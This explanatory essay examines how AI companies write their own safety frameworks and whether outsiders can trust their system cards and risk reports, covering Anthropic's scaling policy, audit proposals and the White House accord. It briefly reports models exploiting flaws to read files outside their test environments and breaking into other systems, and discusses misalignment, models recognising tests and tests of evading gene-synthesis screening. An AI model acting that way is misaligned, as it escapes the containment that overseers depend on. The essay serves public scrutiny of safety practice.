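# Why AI companies set their own safety rules, and whether outsiders can trust their test reports

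## What AI safety reports are, and the argument that outsiders must take them on trust

In an AI safety report, the maker of an AI model describes the dangers it tested the model for, what it found, and why it considers the model safe enough to use. The most important reports come from frontier developers, also called labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that train models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside checks on these companies, counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

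In September 2026, a business considering Anthropic's newest model could read more than 200 pages about its safety in the company's *System Card* (2026). The card covers one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general release, with safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. The business could try Fable and rerun some public benchmarks, but it could not repeat most of the safety tests. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, and several of the results on biological weapons came from specialists using an internal version of the model with its safeguards removed. The business also had little time for testing, because Anthropic released the next version, with a new system card, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

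### What the companies publish

A system card, or model card, accompanies a model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. The September card has chapters on cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's conduct when it works on a computer by itself, and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. The part on biological weapons is fairly typical. Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. A 4 would have meant its insights were comparable to a world-leading expert's. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable ability. In a third automated test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening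 at gene-synthesis companies and assemble into a virus. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, though Anthropic doubts that this test predicts much about working viruses.

Scores like these depend on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. A model that refuses a question seems less capable than it is. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier version without the safeguards, but even that version sometimes refused or underperformed.

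How a company responds to the scores depends on its safety framework, a policy it writes itself that sets out which dangers it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and what it does then. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A higher threshold, CB-2, is the ability to replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Crossing CB-1 brings protections such as filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen and security against theft of the model. Frameworks like this began as voluntary public promises, with no legal penalty for breaking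 them. Anthropic now keeps a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its obligations under a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

A risk report is a company's periodic written argument that the risks from its models are acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers all the company's models as of 15 July, including one it has not released. The chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic then lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.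 Anthropic removed some passages from the public version. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it attributed such cuts to the risk of misuse and to commercial sensitivity.

### Testing, verifying and auditing

These documents mostly report evaluations, which are tests that measure what a model can do or tends to do. Verification means confirming a specific claim with evidence the claimant does not control. The 0.81 on the virology task is an evaluation result. To verify it, someone outside Anthropic would have to confirm that the company ran the task as described, on the model it named, and did not leave out a worse run.

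An audit goes further, because a qualified third party with access to non-public information systematically examines a company's claims or its compliance with a standard. An auditor might check, for example, whether the filters described in a safety report were switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological-weapons help in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on its contractors' conversations. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed that, which is one reason Brundage favours audits of organisations over audits of individual models in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

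It also matters who does the checking. In self-certification, the maker declares that its own product meets a standard. The maker knows the product best but has the most to lose from a bad result. A buyer has good reason to be strict, but a bank that tries a model on its own paperwork sees only the finished product and only its own use of it. A third party neither made the product nor is buying it. The value of its opinion depends on its access, so proposals for AI audits attach an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence the audit supports and how much the auditor takes on the company's word. The deepest access now available goes to the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

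### Brundage's argument

Miles Brundage has made the best-known case against leaving all this to the companies. He led the Policy Research and AGI Readiness teams at OpenAI, as IFP's *Miles Brundage* records. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability in every area.) He left in October 2024 after seven years. In 2025 he co-founded a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It launched publicly on 15 January 2026 together with *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper he wrote with several dozen co-authors.

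"They kind of write their own rules," he said of the labs to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. His comparison was a vacuum cleaner. Somebody who buys one gets a battery that independent laboratories have tested, to rigorous standards, to make sure that it will not catch fire. The buyer of an AI model has the maker's account of the maker's tests. Put as a series of premises, the argument runs:

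1. AI companies choose their own safety tests, decide what counts as passing, and decide what to publish.
2. They have reasons to report favourably.
3. Outsiders cannot check what they report.
4. Other industries in that position ended up with compulsory outside checks.
5. AI companies should therefore have them too.

The claim that companies choose their own tests is mostly right. Anthropic, for example, wrote the new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons that it lists among the changes since its previous risk report. Whether a model passes is often a matter of judgement too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews each new system card on his blog, called the decisions about thresholds "a function of vibes". He said the numbers go up a little with each model, and then the company decides whether the model has crossed a line.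 He thought the decisions were mostly good, but complained that nobody outside knows what biology score would have led to a different one. Brundage's remark that no one forces the labs to work with outside experts needs some qualification, since the European code, as Kahn notes, expects developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access.

The incentive to report favourably is just as easy to establish. A bad result can delay a release, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They add that, across the market, careful developers spend more on safety than careless ones that can make similar claims. But a motive to shade the results doesn't prove that any company has done so, and the premise still needs defending. Some evidence counts against it. Anthropic published the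 worse misalignment rating and the gap in its own filters, and reported that an outside tester had watched Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment. A company intent only on reassurance would have withheld all of this. Still, readers learn of such things when the company chooses to tell them, which for the filters was about fifteen months after the problem began. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought well of the August document on the presumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

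The people who want audits have interests too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, from UL Solutions, which sells product testing and certification, and from the AI Underwriting Company, which works in AI insurance. More auditing would mean more work for several of these organizations. The AI Underwriting Company is also one of AVERI's donors. The paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer. AVERI is a think tank and does not plan to sell audits, though it has pilot projects in mind. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, and Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor supplies a majority of its funding. He also discloses that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits for using their models. These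 interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to judge its premises on the evidence rather than on how many people signed the paper.

The weakest premise, as worded, is that outsiders cannot check the reports, because some can. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw non-public material when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its public *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk was very low.

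The company still sets the terms of outside review. When three METR staff reviewed the misalignment chapter of the August report, they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced wider access for evaluators. Most outsiders get far less access; Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user.

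Members of Congress can't check much more than other outsiders can. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving its models, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, sent the company a list of questions it had not fully answered. The office asked which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Casar cannot count the incidents himself. A more accurate premise would be that outsiders can check only what a company lets them see, which is weaker than the original premise but enough for the argument. Anthropic does not dispute the general point. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress towards its charter that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

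The premise about other industries is a historical claim, and it needs more support than Brundage's battery example can give. Products can be independently tested without a law requiring it. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, as proof that companies will voluntarily pay for certification when customers avoid uncertified goods. They also draw their lessons from fields where outside assessment is already well established, such as aviation and financial auditing, so their examples cannot show how many industries in a similar position went without it.

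The products also differ. A laboratory can buy a battery, knows that the danger is fire, and has a standard to test it against. Standards for frontier AI are, in the paper's word, "nascent", and a company may change a model within weeks of a test. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits are of little use until there are meaningful standards to audit against.

The conclusion that AI companies should face compulsory checks is a policy judgement and does not follow from the facts alone. Someone could accept every premise and still think that auditors would miss the real dangers, or that the burden would fall hardest on the most careful firms. Brundage replies that the case does not depend on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If AI is an ordinary technology, it should get the scrutiny ordinary technologies get, and if it is more than that, the present level of scrutiny makes even less sense.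 He is less attached to legal compulsion than the numbered version suggests. AVERI aims to make auditing universal, and he told Kahn that large customers, insurers and investors could each bring that about by refusing to deal with unaudited labs, and that regulation was another route. He thinks the strictest form of compulsion, government approval before a model's release, "will rarely if ever be the right approach for AI".

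## How AI companies came to write their own safety rules, and how far they have kept them

AI companies began writing their own safety rules when nobody else was writing any. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, no American or European law required developers to test a language model for dangerous abilities before release. The lack of a law left companies free to write their own rules, but it doesn't explain why they chose to or why governments were willing to let them.

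### Why the companies went first

Governments at first asked AI companies for voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies that signed a set of commitments at the White House in 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The United States has not passed the federal law that was supposed to follow.

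Governments also lacked the knowledge. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires the model without its safeguards, specialists who can judge its answers, and engineers who know how to get the best performance from it. In 2023 the companies had the models and many of the engineers. Even Gallagher, who thinks letting the companies lead has since failed, accepts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that there was a reasonable case for it. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to the companies' safety policies and breaches of them. When lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union acted, they built on the companies' existing frameworks.

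The technology also moved faster than rule-making. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy, recalled that language models were essentially chat windows when it wrote the first version. Two and a half years later they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks alone. Laboratory trials of whether models help people do dangerous biology took so long that stronger models were released before the results were in. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that having its own board approve tests in advance was impractical because the best tests changed too often. A legislature would have had even more trouble keeping up. This explains why no law prescribed particular tests, but not why no law required companies to test and report honestly, since a law can do that without naming the tests.

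Another, less flattering explanation is that voluntary rules can keep stricter ones away. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), an economics paper about pollution, models how this can happen. In the model, companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets the rule. Companies anticipate this, so they may restrain themselves just enough at the start to make a campaign not worth the effort.

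Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign to win it would cost 40. The campaign would leave the public 60 better off, so voluntary rules worth slightly more than 60 would be enough to prevent the campaign. The companies would then avoid the law's stricter limits and the cost of lobbying. If the campaign would cost 80, voluntary rules worth a little over 20 would be enough. Companies should therefore restrain themselves most where the public is well organised and a law is a real threat. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals, where companies cut their releases more when membership of conservation groups was higher.

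The public does not lose out in this example, because it gets at least as much as a campaign would have brought it after costs. That holds only if people can see how much restraint they are getting and companies keep it up after the threat has passed. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

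It is hard to establish whether AI companies had this motive. Anthropic hoped for the opposite, that voluntary standards would become the basis of laws, and to some extent they did. Other companies look more like the ones in the model. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. The mismatch could reflect a wish to avoid regulation, but it could also be ordinary inconsistency.

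Lastly, the companies share a reputation. A voter who hears that an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers may not remember whose agent it was, so one company's accident harms them all. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want rules for careless ones, as chemical manufacturers did after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. In July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments. But a shared reputation is a weak motive for any single company to be careful, because each benefits from the others' care even if it takes none itself.

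### From White House promises to safety frameworks

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company look for dangers by attacking the models, to share information about risks, and to guard their model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

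The commitments were loosely worded. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it didn't apply to a new model from a company slightly behind its rivals. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

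Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was more exact. The company promised to bring in stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, if its models reached certain levels of ability. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it understood what such models would be like. Anthropic says it wanted the policy to make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launch, and to start a "race to the top" among its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

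In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would keep such frameworks and follow them. They had until early 2025 to publish them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and a fuller version six months late. Twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025.

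### Inside one framework

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. Anthropic says it has now met the policy's threshold for automated research. The worry is that AI models able to do AI research could speed up the development of their successors so much that every other danger would arrive faster than anyone could prepare for it.

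A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must plausibly lead to further acceleration. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI.

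"Double" the rate of progress here means that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold. Because progress compounds, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough by itself, because doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress.

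Anthropic defines the threshold precisely but has not fixed a test for it. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a written argument that its models are far enough from the threshold, arguing that fixed tests might miss new risks or give a warning too early. Whether the threshold has been met is now a matter of judgement, and in autumn 2026 judgements differed widely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November and based on extensive non-public data, accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Four days later Anthropic wrote in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it, though the company was uncertain. The next day it told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold,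 because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Even so, an outsider would struggle to tell when the threshold was met.

Anthropic would continue its work after crossing the threshold. It plans to respond by doing ambitious security research, keeping complete logs of its internal AI development and using AI to search them for problems, systematically testing its models' alignment, improving its attacks on its own safeguards, and having outsiders review its risk reports. It also lists far more demanding standards that the whole industry should meet at the same point, but says it cannot commit to them alone. Under those standards, a developer should be able to argue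 strongly that even a state-backed team could not use or steal its models to do significantly more catastrophic harm, and that even its own chief executive could not get around the controls.

Anthropic calls its more detailed targets public goals, not hard commitments, and grades itself on them. One goal was to build a method for finding ways past its chemical and biological filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such holes. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reached this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. This goal is better than most because it had a deadline and a defined comparison, even though the company judged the result itself.

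Anthropic's experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that rivals' models are creating the risk anyway. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year an outside firm examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

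Other companies give their leaders similar control over the decision. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

The same two people must propose any change to Anthropic's policy, and the board votes on it in consultation with the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some versions gave outsiders more power. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the right to demand an external review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewer.

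Other changes eased the rules. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect, it dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Under version 3.4, which took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, the research threshold is not met while overall progress is steady or slowing, however much of it is due to AI. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and most of the reasons are sensible, but rules do little to constrain a company that can rewrite them whenever they become awkward.

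### The promise to pause

The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed a promise the company had stood by until then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would have paused if it could not build the safeguards in time.

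Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved unclear in practice. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. This ambiguity made it harder to persuade governments to act, and the US government had lost interest in regulation anyway. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest grade of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently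 not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as against the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's remaining promise depends on its rivals. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to wait, though it says it would strongly consider pausing.

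OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a more direct clause, which allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer. The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Clauses like OpenAI's make sense for each company, but if every company has one, a single careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

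Critics replied that a promise to stop is worth having because it holds under pressure. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically abandoning hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He gave the company credit for saying so openly, which he thought much better than quietly breaking the promise later. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept rules that cut their returns.

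The best defence of the change comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, he said the old version created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, because finding otherwise could have meant a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls. Still, a rule is badly designed if a company does its own measuring and can be harmed by reporting an honest result. Events since then are at least consistent with his view. Nine months after removing the promise to pause, Anthropic declared its research threshold met, when doing so no longer obliged it to stop.

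Yet this is also an argument for keeping the rule and having somebody else do the measuring. Anthropic does not really disagree, since it writes in the policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. Gallagher, who is much more critical of the company, also concludes that the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic.

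### How the companies have scored

The most careful count of kept promises covers the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

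The 16 companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI first at 83% and Apple last at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

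These figures measure published evidence more than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate document, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. Some had good reason not to, since a detailed description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Other scores are too generous. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images partly because half of them made no models that produce either, and so could hardly fail. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they gave credit for any constructive step, because the promises were too vague to support a stricter standard.

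The Future of Life Institute asks a harder question, namely how good a company's safety practice is in absolute terms. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings up to 3 June, mostly from public sources, and sent the companies a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged them. Anthropic came top with a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Four companies appear in both exercises:

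| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Index, overall grade, mid-2026 | Index, grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B− |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C− |

The results of the two exercises are compatible, because a company can do most of what it vaguely promised and still fall well short of what experts think the danger requires.

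The index has its own weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims and assumes that official reports are truthful. The experts chose how much weight to give each heading, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how the final grades were reached. The institute also campaigns on these issues, and it gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which many people who care about safety reject. The broad ranking is probably sound, since Wang and colleagues put the same three companies above Meta using a very different method, but small differences between grades mean little.

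### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project looks for specific promises that a company has broken, whereas scorecards average over many. Its best-known complaint concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, meaning it might seriously help attackers. The Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating, in case the model misused its cyber abilities without being told to.

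OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. Gallagher recounts that on page 29 the company acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that it had no robust way of measuring that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, each examined the text and concluded it was not ambiguous.

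Everyone agrees on what OpenAI did but not on what its rule required, and OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and released the model. Its defence also weakens the rule, because if the safeguards depend on an ability that the company cannot reliably measure, it can always say that the condition has not been met. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the problem itself, and readers could find the passage and argue about it. But no independent body existed to settle the matter before the release.

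The Midas Project has found similar problems at xAI and Google. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google had promised to run new safety tests for any material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its tests of the older model covered the new mode, and later that it had run additional tests, which it did not describe. The xAI case shows that a company can interpret even a numerical limit in its own favor when a product is ready to release. But as a watchdog, the Midas Project looks for such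 cases, so they can't show how often companies keep their promises.

### The White House accord

By September 2026 the pressure on the companies was much greater. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached or broken into systems beyond their tests. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett would have expected companies to offer more restraint at such a moment, and the companies did. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

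The accord has four parts, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out. Each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
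3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

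The original text had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI, and the White House published a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House was less firm about the board committees, saying only that each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by the same date (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

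The timetable is an improvement on 2023, when the White House set no deadlines and required no auditor. Wang and colleagues had gone further, asking for commitments that specify what evidence would show a company had kept them, and suggesting that companies publish an account of what they had done after six months. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the dated commitments requires the company to publish the auditors' findings. A company can meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no date by which the auditors must finish.

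## How a lab's safety test becomes a published report

Six AI companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. Those auditors will start from tests that the companies chose, ran and wrote up themselves. This section traces one test in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the test in enough detail to show where decisions were made. The test measures whether the model can design RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, as well as human specialists can.

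### Choosing the threat and building the task

Anthropic began with CB-2, the ability to stand in for scarce weapons experts. Nobody can safely test that ability from start to finish, so the company tests individual skills that a weapons project would require. It chose designing genetic sequences because a team would need that skill both to enhance a pathogen and to create a new toxin. Anthropic treats the result as an early warning that cannot establish on its own whether a model has reached CB-2.

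OpenAI also chooses which threat to test for. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's hypothesis that designing new pathogens is an important bottleneck for anyone developing a new biological weapon. OpenAI ran three tests of that skill, alongside expert and outside testing, to decide whether its GPT-5.6 models had reached Critical, its highest risk level. If the bottleneck is instead growing or spreading a pathogen, a model could do badly on all three tests and still be dangerous. Readers rarely see the other threats a company considered and set aside.

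Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied the RNA task. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement, but is not told what was measured. It has to predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that should score as high as possible. Dyno has not published the data, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and the model's results can be compared with theirs.

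A company also decides when to retire a test. Anthropic has come to doubt its DNA-screening test and plans to drop it from future cards. It did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores. Both decisions are sensible, and Anthropic explained them. But if a company dropped a test because the result was awkward and didn't disclose it, most readers would not notice.

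### Which version, and how hard to try

A company saves many snapshots of a model during training, and they can differ in ability and behaviour. Anthropic ran the RNA test on the final version of Mythos 5.1. The outside experts who tried to plan attacks with the model generally used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the released one, and says this modestly reduces confidence in its conclusions. This concession is bigger than it sounds, because Anthropic's case that the model falls short of CB-2 depends largely on the weaknesses those experts found.

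Different versions of a model can share a name. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, paying ChatGPT users got the new version, while its coding tool Codex kept the July version. OpenAI published a separate card and distinguished the two by month, but a customer who looks up "GPT-5.6 Sol" could still easily read about the wrong one.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Dyno's human participants were told to spend no more than two or three hours. The similar time limits make the comparison reasonably fair, but a risk assessment doesn't need a fair comparison, because a team trying to make a weapon would not stop after two hours. Such a team could also buy more tokens, since a million costs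 at most $40 at the standard prices Anthropic charges for the model's successor.

Anthropic also ran a more generous version of the test, which gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its standard results were not the best it could do. Because Anthropic made all three changes at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra time and tokens rather than the old reports.

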